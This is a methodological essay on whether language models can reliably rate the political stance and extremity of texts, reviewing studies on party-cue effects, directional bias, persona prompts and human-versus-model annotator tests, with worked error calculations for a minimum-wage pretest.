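Two studies from 2026 compared models with people on texts much like the minimum-wage answers. One of them, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, reported a correlation of 0.626 between the ratings of three models and three volunteers. The volunteers came from a university research lab in Taiwan and were judging where answers fell in US politics, so they were not typical readers of such answers. The models rated from −10 to +10, with a description for each range, while the volunteers used a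 different scale.

One result in that study suggests that strength is harder for models to judge than direction. The models' rankings of the answers' baseline political leanings correlated at 0.91 or more. But when the study subtracted those baseline scores to measure how far a user's identity and opinion had moved an answer, the rankings of two models correlated at only 0.38 to 0.76. As with Amouyal and colleagues' sentence pairs, subtracting leaves a smaller difference that is harder to measure.

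The other check gave a better result. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models change their political stance to match a user's wording. Three models scored the stance of each open-ended answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the median. Three of the researchers then rated 200 of the answers, 20 on each of ten issues such as immigration and gun control.

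| Comparison on the 200 answers | Correlation | Same score | Same side | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of three models and median of three people | 0.85 | 64.0% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Two people (average of three pairs) | 0.77 | 54.5% | 75.9% | 90.6% |
| Two models (average of three pairs) | 0.79 | 64.8% | 78.7% | 91.8% |

"Same side" in the table means that both ratings were for, both against or both neutral. People and models agreed about equally well, which is encouraging. But the 0.85 correlation is between the human median and the models' median, and medians are less noisy than single ratings. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.77, one more person's ratings should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.84, and the average of a second panel of three should correlate with it at about 0.91. Medians behave a little differently from averages, but the three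 models together seem to have matched the human median about as well as one more person would have. Combining models didn't help much, since one of the three, Command A, correlated with the human median at 0.87 by itself.

Neither study reports a same-side correlation. With *u* at 0.4, the range-restriction formula would lower 0.85 to 0.54 and 0.626 to 0.31, but the real spreads could be different. As another rough indication, the models and people in the table agreed on the side for 80.5% of the answers and on the exact score for 64.0%, so when they agreed on the side, they also agreed on the strength about four times out of five. That overstates the models' ability to judge strength, because a five-point scale has only two strengths on each side, and the scores automatically match when both call an answer neutral.

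One of the three people agreed with the other two noticeably less than they did with each other. This person seems to have rated answers that hedged or declined to take a clear position as neutral. Such answers could easily be rated −1 or +1 instead, and ordinary readers on a panel would probably disagree about whether they are neutral. Members of a research team also know the scale's purpose better than those readers would.

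The 200 answers also came from the study's easier material. All were written by models that anyone can download, and judging models' ratings of answers from those models correlated at 0.70 to 0.79 between pairs of judges. For answers from three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), the correlations were only 0.44 to 0.62, possibly because these models took milder positions, which would narrow the range. A team that uses a commercial model to write its stimuli can't assume that the 0.85 applies to those texts.

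### Accurate averages, unreliable single answers

The same study shows how models can measure an average well while disagreeing about the answers that make it up. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked ten models about political issues in opposing terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another version, they included assumptions that favored one side. They then calculated how far the wording or the assumptions shifted the average stance.

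Any two judging models agreed on which side an answer took, or that it was neutral, only 61% to 72% of the time. Yet the study's conclusions hardly depended on which judge it used. All 60 average effects (ten models, two kinds of change and three judges) were positive and statistically significant. Using a single judge instead of the median changed an effect by just 0.09 points on average.

Averaging explains the contrast. Each effect compares answers to 115 questions in one version with answers to 115 in the other, and the models answered every question five times. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 and are independent between questions. Even if repeating the questions doesn't reduce the error, the difference between the two averages will typically be off by only about 0.1. If the judge rates every answer half a point too high, subtracting one average from the other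 removes that error.

The choice of judge mattered much more when the result depended on where individual answers fell. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues counted how often the changed terms moved an answer from one side of neutral to the other. The rate was 9.8% using the median score of the seven downloadable models, 7.8% using Command A alone, and 20.5% using Llama 4 Scout alone.

Choosing stimuli also depends on individual answers. The minimum-wage team will have only two answers at each step, and averaging two independent errors only reduces their standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.57. A model's answers could therefore be right about which batch of drafts is stronger on average and still be a poor guide to which drafts the team should use.

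### How often an answer lands on the wrong step

An error of 0.8 of a step is a reasonable value to try for the minimum-wage team because it matches Qwen's RMSE for the advertisements. If the errors are normally distributed and average zero, the model's ratings will correlate with the answers' true positions at 0.93 over all 84 answers and at 0.71 among those on one side, which would make it an excellent model by the usual standards.

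The table shows how often it would make mistakes compared with the earlier ten-person panel, whose mean rating has a typical error of 0.45. The first two rows are for an answer whose true position is at the center of a step other than −3 or +3.

| Outcome | Model (error 0.8) | Panel of ten (error 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer placed on the right step | 47% | 74% |
| Answer placed on the right step or a neighboring one | 94% | 99.9% |
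| Two answers one step apart put in the wrong order | 19% | 6% |
| Two answers two steps apart put in the wrong order | 4% | 0.1% |

An answer's rating must be within half a step of its true position to land on the right step. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.8 steps is that small only 47% of the time. When two answers are compared, both ratings contain error, so the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or 1.13 steps. The model reverses two answers that are one step apart when this error exceeds one step in the wrong direction.

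If the team uses the model's ratings to fill its graded set of 14 answers, it can expect only seven or eight to be on the right step. About a quarter of the answers that the model places at +1 will actually be neutral, and another 3% will argue mildly against a raise. Picking only answers whose unrounded scores are very close to +1 barely helps, because about half of those are also misplaced.

The same model is much more useful if the experiment needs only mild and strong answers. If the team used −3, −1, +1 and +3, the model would put answers from neighboring steps in the wrong order only 4% of the time. Whether a model can separate texts on the same side therefore depends heavily on how far apart they need to be.

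These calculations assume that the model's errors don't depend on a text's side or tone. If the model also rates calm answers half a step too mild and heated ones half a step too strong, a calm +2 and a heated +1 will get the same score on average. The model will then put them in the wrong order half the time instead of 19% of the time.

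## Do political cues and rater groups distort model ratings?

Random errors put some answers on the wrong step, but they affect both sides of an issue about equally. Errors that depend on politics are more harmful because all the answers on one side can then seem milder or stronger to readers than their labels suggest.

Politics could distort a model's ratings in several ways. The model might rate the same sentence differently under a Republican's name than under a Democrat's. Even without names, it might overrate the extremity of texts on one political side more than on the other. The size of that difference is the directional offset. The model's ratings might also match how Democrats see the texts but not how Republicans see them. A model could have any of these faults without the others, so each needs its own test.

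A model's own political answers can't replace those tests. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents saw a left-leaning slant in many models' answers, but a model that favors a higher minimum wage when asked may still rate other people's arguments accurately. Hinckley's prejudiced and sympathetic students held opposing views but still put the statements in nearly the same order. A model could also give balanced answers about the minimum wage and still rate a call to abolish it as milder than readers do.

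Human raters' political views can also have little relation to their ratings. For *Ideological asymmetries in online hostility, intimidation, obscenity, and prejudice*, research assistants labeled tweets for features such as hateful and threatening language. Eight of the eleven also placed themselves on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Their politics had almost no correlation with whether they found hateful language (0.009) or threats (0.011) in a tweet. The correlation was larger for stereotypes (−0.136), which the more liberal raters found more often. These eight raters leaned liberal, averaging 2.46, so a more politically varied group might have shown larger differences.

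### One statement under different party names

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested whether people interpret a political statement differently when they think they know which party made it. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, removed anything that identified the party, and randomly assigned each statement a party's name or no name. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could be attributed to the Greens, the center-left Social Democrats, the center-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. Ten coders labeled each statement's stance on immigration as positive, negative or neutral/unclear.

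The coders gave more positive labels to statements with the Greens' name and more negative labels to statements with the Freedom Party's. The names of the two center parties had no detectable effect. The paper's abstract describes the Freedom Party result the other way round, but a later analysis of the same data shows a clear shift toward "negative". Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer think coders relied on party names mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

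Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each model labeled every statement five times, once without a party name and once with each of the four party names. They set the temperature to zero, used a fresh conversation for every statement, repeated the exercise ten times and kept the majority label.

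Adding the Greens' name to a statement made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label it positive, while adding the Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to label it negative. Unlike the human coders, the models also reacted to the center parties. The Social Democrats' name made a positive label 6.7 points more likely. The People's Party's name made labels more negative, but this effect was smaller and was statistically significant only in calculations that allowed for differences among the statements.

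These percentages are not directly comparable with the human results, because the 13.9-point shift averages over all the statements, including many that are too clear for a party's name to matter. An earlier version of the work, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), used one method for both people and models and calculated the effect on a typical statement. By that measure, the Greens' name made a person 22 points more likely to give a positive label and a model 45.6 points more likely.

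Part of that difference may come from the models' consistency. The method measures how far a name moves the labels relative to how much they vary for other reasons, and models' labels vary less than people's. For example, when a statement seemed negative without a name, the models labeled it negative nearly 100% of the time under the Freedom Party's name, while people did so 80% of the time.

Party names had a particularly one-sided effect on neutral statements. When GPT-4o saw the Social Democrats' name, it changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. The human coders changed similar shares in each direction, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than a reaction to the party. If the same happens with ratings of strength, cues will most distort ratings of the mildest answers in a graded set, where a small shift can make the model report a stance that readers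 don't see.

Krippendorff's alpha between the models' labels and the human coders' labels averaged 0.43 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's alpha was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' name but only 0.37 for statements with the Freedom Party's. A team that checked the model on one party's texts could therefore badly misjudge its accuracy on another's.

Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect, and raising the temperature to 1 or 1.25 mostly made the labels more random. The effect depended much more on the subject. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive issues, and found that the choice of party made no systematic difference. This fits their explanation that models have learned which party tends to hold which position, since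 there is little to learn when parties have no well-known position. American parties do have well-known positions on the minimum wage.

These results concern a statement's direction, not its strength. The models are old, and all the texts were in German. The results show that a party's name can change a model's label, but the minimum-wage team can't use them to estimate how many steps a name would move a current model's rating.

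### When a cue belongs in the rating

A party's name can also be real evidence of what a statement means. *Labelling affects agreement with political statements of right-wing populist parties* gives the example of a statement that Germany should limit migration. Readers may take it to mean specific restrictions and a rather low number of migrants when it carries a right-wing populist party's name, while the same words may sound more tolerant under another party's name. This is only a proposed explanation, because the study measured agreement with statements, not how extreme they seemed. If it is right, a party's name can make a text more extreme in the sense that a pretest measures.

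A name's effect on a model's rating is therefore an error only if it differs from the name's effect on readers. The panel and the model should both rate an answer as participants in the experiment will see it, with a senator's endorsement included only if participants will see that endorsement.

The minimum-wage team's answers come from an AI system and aren't labeled with a party, but the team could easily add a cue by accident. It might mention in the prompt that a particular company's model wrote the answers, or that they came from a batch labeled "strongly for". It can test for this by rating the same answers with and without the extra information and comparing the scores.

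### Sources and newer models

Current models can still react strongly to a source. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, summarizes a preregistered experiment with 2,976 ratings. The models scored the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1, and Loi attributed each argument to two different organizations in separate requests. One pair of arguments was about American AI policy. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave these average scores:

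| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, a left-wing antiwar group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The effect of the group's name depended on the argument. The national-security argument scored much lower when it was attributed to a group that would be unlikely to make it. A simple preference for College Republicans would have raised both arguments' scores by the same amount, and a simple difference in quality between the arguments would have been the same under both names, so neither explains the result. A team therefore can't measure how much a source changes a model's rating of one text and subtract that amount from its ratings of all the others.

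Loi found gaps of this kind larger than 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss topic for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-4o stayed below 0.05 on every pair tested, although it had reacted to party names in Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment. A model can therefore pass one test for source effects and fail another. Because the two studies used different tasks, GPT-4o's smaller gaps don't show that older models are less sensitive to sources.

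The experiment is limited as evidence about pretests because Loi's models judged how good an argument was, and a weak argument can take an extreme stance. The experiment also had no version without a source, so we can't tell whether CODEPINK's name lowered the national-security score or College Republicans' name raised it. An earlier, exploratory audit by Loi suggests that an unexpected source can either raise or lower a score. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its score for an argument because the position seemed out of character for the party. In another, it raised the score on the grounds that a politician who changes his mind must have had good reasons.

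Attribution can matter even when the named author is the model itself. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models judging moral dilemmas were far more likely to commit to a judgment when the prompt presented it as their own earlier view, mainly because of the word "your". This effect was large in older models and much smaller in five newer ones. Moral dilemmas are very different from stance ratings, but the minimum-wage team can easily avoid any such effect by never telling a model that it wrote an answer or how it rated that answer before.

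Removing names from the prompt won't help if the cue is inside the text. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, three researchers labeled headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict for bias, using seven categories. Cohen's kappa was 0.65 to 0.68 between the researchers, but only 0.338 between their final labels and GPT-5's when the model received no definitions. They report that the models often mistook a quoted speaker's views for the author's. A model could make the same mistake with a balanced answer about the minimum wage that quotes an angry union leader and an angry restaurant owner. If it gives one quotation more weight, it could rate the answer +1 or −1 when readers see it as neutral.

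### Sentiment as a political cue

A text's tone toward politicians can also influence a model more than it influences people. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) used 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, a media-bias rating company, had labeled left, center or right. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B labeled the same articles. Chatterjee also trained a second version of GPT-4o-mini on the experts' labels. Llama then scored how positive each article was about topics such as Donald Trump, health care and the Democratic Party.

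Chatterjee used double machine learning to estimate how much sentiment toward a topic changes the label. The method first predicts both the sentiment and the label from the topics an article covers, then checks whether the parts it couldn't predict are correlated. If articles that are unusually positive about Trump for their mix of topics are also unusually likely to be labeled "right", the method attributes the difference to sentiment.

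An increase of one standard deviation in positive sentiment toward Trump moved the experts' labels 0.043 to the right, on a scale where left is 0, center is 1 and right is 2. It moved Llama's labels by 0.106, about two and a half times as far, and those of the specially trained GPT-4o-mini by 0.045. A second analysis compared articles from the lower and upper quartiles of sentiment toward Trump. The estimated shift was 0.135 for the experts, 0.255 for the ordinary GPT-4o-mini and 0.316 for Llama.

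The effect had the same direction in all four sets of labels for six topics, including both parties. Positive sentiment toward Republicans moved labels to the right, and toward Democrats, to the left. The ordinary models thus exaggerated a cue for both parties that the experts also used. This exaggeration needn't produce a directional offset, but it would raise the rating of a mild answer that happens to praise a Democratic governor, which could put the answer on the wrong step.

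A model's accuracy did not predict how much it exaggerated. Llama matched the experts' labels somewhat better than the ordinary GPT-4o-mini (average F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.50), but it usually had larger sentiment effects.

The Llama result may be inflated because Llama scored both sentiment and ideology, so a mistake about an article could affect both scores and make them look more closely related. That can't explain the inflated effects for GPT-4o-mini, which only labeled ideology. However, the analysis didn't account for other differences between articles, such as which outlet published them, and AllSides' experts may not see articles as ordinary readers do. The evidence therefore suggests but doesn't establish that these models overreact to sentiment, and the exact multiples deserve little weight.

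### Measuring a directional offset

Even if the team removes every cue it can find, the model may still treat the two sides differently. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment, the two OpenAI models labeled immigration statements more negatively than people did when no party was named. Those labels were for the direction of a stance, but models' ratings of its strength could differ from people's in the same way.

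To check for a directional offset, the minimum-wage team subtracts the panel's extremity rating of each answer from the model's. It averages these errors separately for answers opposing a raise and answers supporting one, then subtracts the supporting average from the opposing average. If the model rates opposing answers an average of 0.6 points more extreme than the panel does, and supporting answers 0.1 points more extreme, the directional offset is 0.5.

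The same two numbers can describe a model that rates every answer 0.35 too extreme and also shifts it 0.25 toward the "against" end. These errors add up to 0.6 for answers against a raise and partly cancel to leave 0.1 for answers in favor. A constant shift in position therefore creates a directional offset twice its size. If a study reports only how far a model's positions differ from people's on average, the shift can look small even though its effect on a comparison between the two sides is twice as large.

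A correlation would hardly reveal the problem. The table shows one way a model could have an offset of 0.5. Because ratings can't go beyond −3 or +3, the errors all fall on the milder answers.

| Panel's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|
| −3 | −3.00 |
| −2 | −2.90 |
| −1 | −1.90 |
| 0 | 0.00 |
| +1 | +1.15 |
| +2 | +2.15 |
| +3 | +3.00 |

With equal numbers of answers at each step, the Pearson correlation is 0.99 and the rank correlation is 1. Among answers on the same side, the correlations are still high, at 0.90 for answers against a raise and almost 1 for answers in favor.

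A team that trusted this model would still choose an unbalanced graded set. It would pick answers the model rated −1.90 for the "−2" step, although readers see them as −1, and answers rated +2.15 for the "+2" step, which readers see as +2. If distrust grows in proportion to perceived strength, the "+2" answers will cause twice as much distrust as the "−2" answers. The team might then report that people distrust an AI system more for supporting a raise than for opposing one, when the unbalanced answers had caused the difference.

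### Mirrored answers

An offset measured on ordinary answers can have a nonpolitical cause. If the answers against a raise happen to be angrier and the model overrates angry texts, the calculation will show a directional offset, even though the model would also overrate an angry answer in favor of a raise.

To separate the two explanations, the team writes mirrored pairs of answers, which take opposite sides but match in length, tone, number of concessions and size of the proposed change. For example, one answer might calmly recommend raising the minimum wage by $2, and the other cutting it by $2.

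Matching the wording doesn't guarantee that readers will find the two equally extreme. Governments often raise minimum wages and very rarely cut them, so a $2 cut may well seem more drastic. If the model rates the cut as more extreme, it could be describing readers' perceptions correctly. The team still needs the panel to rate both answers, and the offset is the difference between two errors:

offset = (*M*against − *P*against) − (*M*for − *P*for)

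Here *M* is the model's average extremity rating and *P* is the panel's. Suppose the model rates the cuts at 2.4 and the raises at 1.4, a gap of 1.0, while the panel rates them at 1.8 and 1.3, a gap of 0.5. The model's gap alone would overstate its bias, because half of it reflects a difference that readers also see. The offset is the remaining 0.5.

The team needs a fair number of pairs to measure an offset precisely. Its 84 answers include 36 on each side. If the model has a typical error of 0.8 on single answers and a ten-person panel has one of 0.45, the estimated offset has a standard error of about 0.22. An offset of 0.5 would probably be detectable, but one of 0.2 would be indistinguishable from random error. Mirroring improves the estimate because errors caused by shared features, such as tone, cancel within each pair. If those features account for half the variance in the model's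 errors, the standard error falls to 0.17.

### Which readers does the model match?

An offset from the whole panel's average doesn't show whether the model's ratings differ from everyone's or match one party's. Suppose Democrats give answers supporting a raise an average extremity of 1.8 and answers opposing it 2.4, while Republicans do the reverse. Each party then rates the other side's answers as more extreme than its own side's. Hinckley found a slight tendency of this kind among his white students, and Hovland and Sherif found a stronger one among committed judges.

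A panel with equal numbers from each party would give both sets of answers an average of 2.1. A model whose ratings matched the Democrats' exactly would underrate the answers supporting a raise by 0.3 and overrate the answers opposing one by 0.3, for a directional offset of 0.6. It would show no error if the team compared it only with Democrats.

An unbalanced panel can also make an accurate model seem to have an offset. If three quarters of the panel are Democrats, as in the earlier example, its averages are 1.95 for answers in favor and 2.25 for answers against. A model that rates both sets 2.1 matches a balanced readership perfectly, but it will seem to have an offset of −0.3 until the team weights the panel by party.

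Calculating the model's correlation with each party's raters separately can also mislead if one party has more raters, because averages over more raters are more reliable. Suppose the panel has 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, and that any two raters from the same party correlate at 0.20 on answers from one side, as people did on the congressional Democrats' tweets. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the Democrats' averages have a reliability of 0.88 and the Republicans' 0.71. An error-free model would be expected to correlate with them at 0.94 and 0.85. The model would seem to capture Democrats' judgments better only because more Democrats had rated the texts. Comparing the model with equal numbers of raters from each party avoids this.

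The team also has to compare the average errors, because a correlation would miss a constant gap between the parties like the 0.6 in the example above.

Le Mens and Gallego's within-party correlations group tweets by the author's party, not ratings by the rater's party, so they can't show which group of readers GPT-4o's ratings match.

### Asking a model to imitate a group

A team without enough Republican raters might ask a model to rate each answer as a Republican would. This persona prompt is useful only if it reproduces the difference between real groups' ratings, and matching the overall average isn't enough to show that.

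Suppose the real averages for the answers in favor are 1.8 among Democrats and 2.4 among Republicans, as before, and the model gives 1.4 and 2.8 when imitating each group. The average of the two imitations is 2.1, which is correct for a readership split evenly between the parties. But the gap between them is 1.4, more than double the real gap of 0.6. A team that used the imitations to find answers both parties see alike would wrongly reject many that qualify.

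To test persona prompts, the team should have real members of both parties rate a sample of answers, then compare the gap between the parties on each answer with the gap in the model's ratings. If the model's gaps are the right size on average and are largest for the same answers, the prompts have reproduced a real difference. If its gaps are large for every answer, the model may only have applied a stereotype of how Republicans react.

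Vallejo Vera and Driggers' results give some reason to expect exaggeration. Asking the models to answer as an "average citizen" or as a "citizen with low information" slightly increased the effect of party names, which was already larger in the models than in the human coders. Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest that the models treat such citizens as people who rely heavily on party labels. That might be true of real citizens, and the study can't rule it out because it compared the models with ten coders working from instructions. Neither persona belonged to a party, so the result is only indirect evidence about how models imitate Republicans or Democrats.

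### Steering a model toward particular raters

Another approach is to adjust the model's scores with examples from the people it should match. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, did this with Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small models that anyone can download. The models labeled tweets left, center or right on twelve kinds of issue, such as migration and military force.

Before a model gives a label, it calculates a raw score for each possible one, and the label with the highest score wins. Xia and colleagues left the model itself unchanged and corrected these scores:

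new Left = Left − *s* − *g*/2

new Center = Center + *μg*

new Right = Right + *μs* − *g*/2

A positive *s* lowers the Left score and raises the Right score, and a negative *s* does the opposite. The other quantity, *g*, is never negative. It lowers the Left and Right scores equally and raises the Center score, which helps when the model assigns a political stance to a neutral tweet. Simple formulas calculate *s* and *g* for each tweet from the model's internal representation of the text. *μ* lies between 0 and 1 and limits how much the correction adds to the other labels. Xia and colleagues fitted the whole correction with 20% of the human-labeled tweets on each issue.

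The correction raised Qwen's accuracy from 45% to 66% and Llama's from 47% to 67%. Giving the models five examples of each label in the prompt added only 4 and 7 points, respectively. This suggests that the models' internal representations contained political information that the models didn't use well in their ordinary answers.

Xia and colleagues report that, before the correction, Qwen labeled tweets "left" almost regardless of the human label. Their own figures suggest that it sometimes gave other labels, because its average F1 over the three labels was 0.37, and a model that gave the same label every time could reach at most 0.33. A strong tendency toward "left" would still be a serious fault in a rater. The models in the study are small and date from 2024, so larger or newer ones may not share this tendency.

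Although Xia and colleagues present the method as a way to match particular annotators, they report results by issue, not by annotator or party. They show that a modest number of human labels can correct a model toward the labels in one collection, but not that separate corrections could reproduce how Republicans and Democrats see the same text. The method also assigns one of three labels, so the minimum-wage team would have to adapt it to measure the strength of a stance.

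Any correction learned from people will also reflect their perceptions. Sentiment affected the ratings of Chatterjee's specially trained GPT-4o-mini about as much as it affected those of AllSides' experts, because the model had learned from the experts' labels. Training a model mostly on Democrats' ratings would make it better at predicting what Democrats perceive.

### Removing cues and combining models

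Telling a model to ignore a party's name doesn't work reliably, so the team should delete any name that participants won't see. If a cue has to stay, such as a mention of a Republican senator, the team could substitute a Democrat's name and have the model rate both versions. If the ratings differ greatly, people would need to check the answer. Subtler cues, such as "job creators" or "living wage", are harder to remove because readers use them to judge the stance, and replacing them would change the text being tested.

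Averaging ratings from several companies' models can't remove errors that all the models share, including a directional offset. The average may still look more dependable than any single model's ratings, because it changes less when the team replaces one of the models.

Party names can shift the labels of models from different companies in the same direction. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment, all four models, from OpenAI and Meta, gave more positive labels to text attributed to the Greens and more negative ones to text attributed to the Freedom Party. Combining the models' labels would have preserved both effects. The effect of the People's Party's name varied more between models, so averaging would have been more useful there.

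*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) averaged scores from two competing companies' models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which rated the stance of AI-written answers on a scale from 0 to 10. On 145 answers from a pilot, the average correlated with one human coder's scores at 0.74 and was within a point of them 78% of the time. But the models' scores still differed from the coder's by an average of 0.54 points in one direction, and by 0.66 on the 78 answers to the study's test question.

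If the difference of 0.54 were the same for answers on both sides of the scale's midpoint, the directional offset would be 1.08 points. That is about two thirds of a step on the minimum-wage team's scale, enough to put many answers on the wrong step. With only one human coder, we can't tell whether the models' ratings or the person's were unusual. Ratings from a dozen more people might settle this, but adding a third company's model wouldn't.

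## How much human rating is still needed?

A directional offset, or a tone that every model misreads, can be detected only if people rate some of the same texts as the model. The minimum-wage team therefore has to decide how many answers to show people and how many people should see each one. Having a panel rate everything is the safest plan, so any plan that uses a model has to cost less than that.

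### What a screen saves

If 30 people rate all 84 answers, the team collects 2,520 ratings. If a model rates the answers first and the team keeps the best six candidates for each step, the panel gives 1,260 ratings to the 42 remaining answers. To check the model's screening, the panel also rates ten of the rejected answers, drawn at random, which adds 300 ratings. The total is 1,560, or 38% fewer than if people rated every answer.

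At the 9 pence per rating that Le Mens and Gallego paid, screening saves only £86, although people would probably charge more to read a full answer than a tweet. The saving grows if the team starts with 800 drafts, because a full panel would then need 24,000 ratings, costing £2,160, while the screened plan would still need 1,560, costing £140.

The check on rejected answers can catch a widespread problem but may miss a smaller one. If the model has badly misrated 14 of the 42 rejected answers, a random sample of ten will miss all 14 only about 1% of the time. If it has badly misrated five, the sample will miss all five 24% of the time.

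### How many answers to keep

Six answers per step may seem generous when the graded set needs only two. But a model with a typical error of 0.8 of a step puts just 47% of answers on the right step. If each answer the team keeps has a 47% chance of belonging at its step, the chance of having fewer than two correct answers there is:

four kept: 0.53⁴ + 4 × 0.47 × 0.53³ = 0.36

six kept: 0.53⁶ + 6 × 0.47 × 0.53⁵ = 0.14

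These figures don't include answers moved from other steps. When the panel finds that a supposed +2 is a +1, the team can move it to the +1 step. If the model's errors are random, about 24% of the answers it places at each neighboring step belong at +1. Counting them lowers the risk of a shortage to about 6% with four answers per step and 1% with six.

The lower figures are too optimistic for a model that clusters its ratings on a few steps of the scale, because other steps may have fewer than six candidates.

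### What 30 raters can measure

Suppose individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, slightly more than in the earlier examples. The mean of *n* ratings then has a standard error of 1.5/√*n*. With 30 raters, the standard error is 0.27, and the panel assigns an answer that belongs at the center of a step to that step 93% of the time. With 15 raters, the standard error is 0.39, and the panel chooses the right step 80% of the time.

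For a pool of only 84 answers, screening with people takes fewer ratings than screening with the model. Ten people could rate every answer (840 ratings), and 20 others could rate the best four candidates for each step (560 ratings). The total is 1,400 ratings, compared with 1,560 when the model does the screening. The first ten raters would also screen more accurately than the model, putting about 71% of answers on the right step. Using the model takes fewer human ratings only when the pool has more than 100 answers.

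Comparing groups of readers takes many more people, because both groups' means contain error. If the team tests whether Democrats and Republicans see an answer differently, the difference between their means has a standard error of √(2 × 1.5²/*n*) with *n* people in each group. To get this down to 0.2, the team needs 2 × 1.5²/0.2² = 112.5, or 113 people per group. If those 226 people rated only the 14 answers in the graded set, they would give 3,164 ratings, more than the full panel gives for the whole pool.

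In a 30-person panel with 15 people from each party, the difference between the parties' average ratings has a standard error of 0.55 steps, so the panel could easily miss a gap of 0.6 steps.

The team needs fewer people if it only wants the average gap over several answers. Suppose a third of the variance in ratings comes from habits that a person brings to every answer, such as avoiding the ends of the scale. If everyone rates 12 answers, 44 people per group are enough. Because these habits don't average out across answers, the team would still need at least 38 people per group however many answers each person rated.

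### Can a model take one rater's place?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether a model can replace human raters. The test sets aside one rater at a time and compares both that person and the model with the remaining raters.

Suppose three people rate an answer +1, +2 and +2, and the model rates it +2. When the test sets aside the person who said +1, the other two said +2, so the model is closer to them than that person is, which counts as a success for the model. When it sets aside someone who said +2, the model and that person are equally close to the remaining two, and the tie counts as a success for both. For numerical ratings, the test measures closeness by the RMSE between one rating and those of the remaining raters.

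Repeating this for every answer gives two proportions for each person: how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Because the model is cheaper, the method subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's proportion. The model beats the person if its own proportion is significantly higher than this reduced one in a paired t-test. Because there is one t-test per person, a correction keeps the expected share of false wins at 5%. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

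The test includes an allowance, ε, so a model can be slightly worse than every rater and still pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The value is highest for experts because their time costs the most.

The test needs at least three people, and each should rate at least 30 texts. In experiments with ten datasets and six models from 2024 or earlier, 50 to 100 texts were usually enough, but an ε of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. The minimum-wage team would use 0.1 for a lay panel, so its 84 answers are too few. Testing the answers on each side separately would be wise, but it would leave only 36 per test.

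On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompt. But a model can pass while barely distinguishing between texts. When people rated the consistency of news summaries, 89% of the majority ratings were 5 out of 5, and a model that always answered 5 would have passed. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare ratings more weight. A team whose drafts are mostly +2 would need that version, since a model that rated nearly every draft +2 might otherwise pass.

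A bigger problem for a pretest is that the test compares the model with one person, while the team relies on the mean of 30. Passing therefore shows only that the model could replace one member of the panel. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the model with a typical error of 0.8 will be closer than a given person to the other 29 raters about 68% of the time, ignoring ties, so it will pass comfortably. Yet it puts fewer than half of the answers on the right step, and its error is about what the team would get by averaging three or four people (1.5²/0.8² = 3.5).

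### When different people rate different texts

Online panels often divide the texts among many people, so no one person rates enough of them to be compared with the model. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to this situation. It draws a random sample of texts, with repeats allowed, and three human ratings of each text. It then replaces one of the three ratings with the model's and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. It repeats this 300 times.

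By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by up to 10% when the model's rating replaces the human one. If people's alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so the mixed panel's alpha can be up to 0.06 lower. The model passes if the drop in alpha stays within this limit in at least 95% of the samples.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model could use whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best. The second figure is inflated because a model with several chances is more likely to pass by luck. A team that tries several prompts should test the best one on new texts.

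Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. All eleven text models passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a persuasion dataset. On that dataset, alpha among the human raters was 0.31, and adding a model's ratings lowered it to 0.18 or less. The models tested included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the failures weren't limited to older models.

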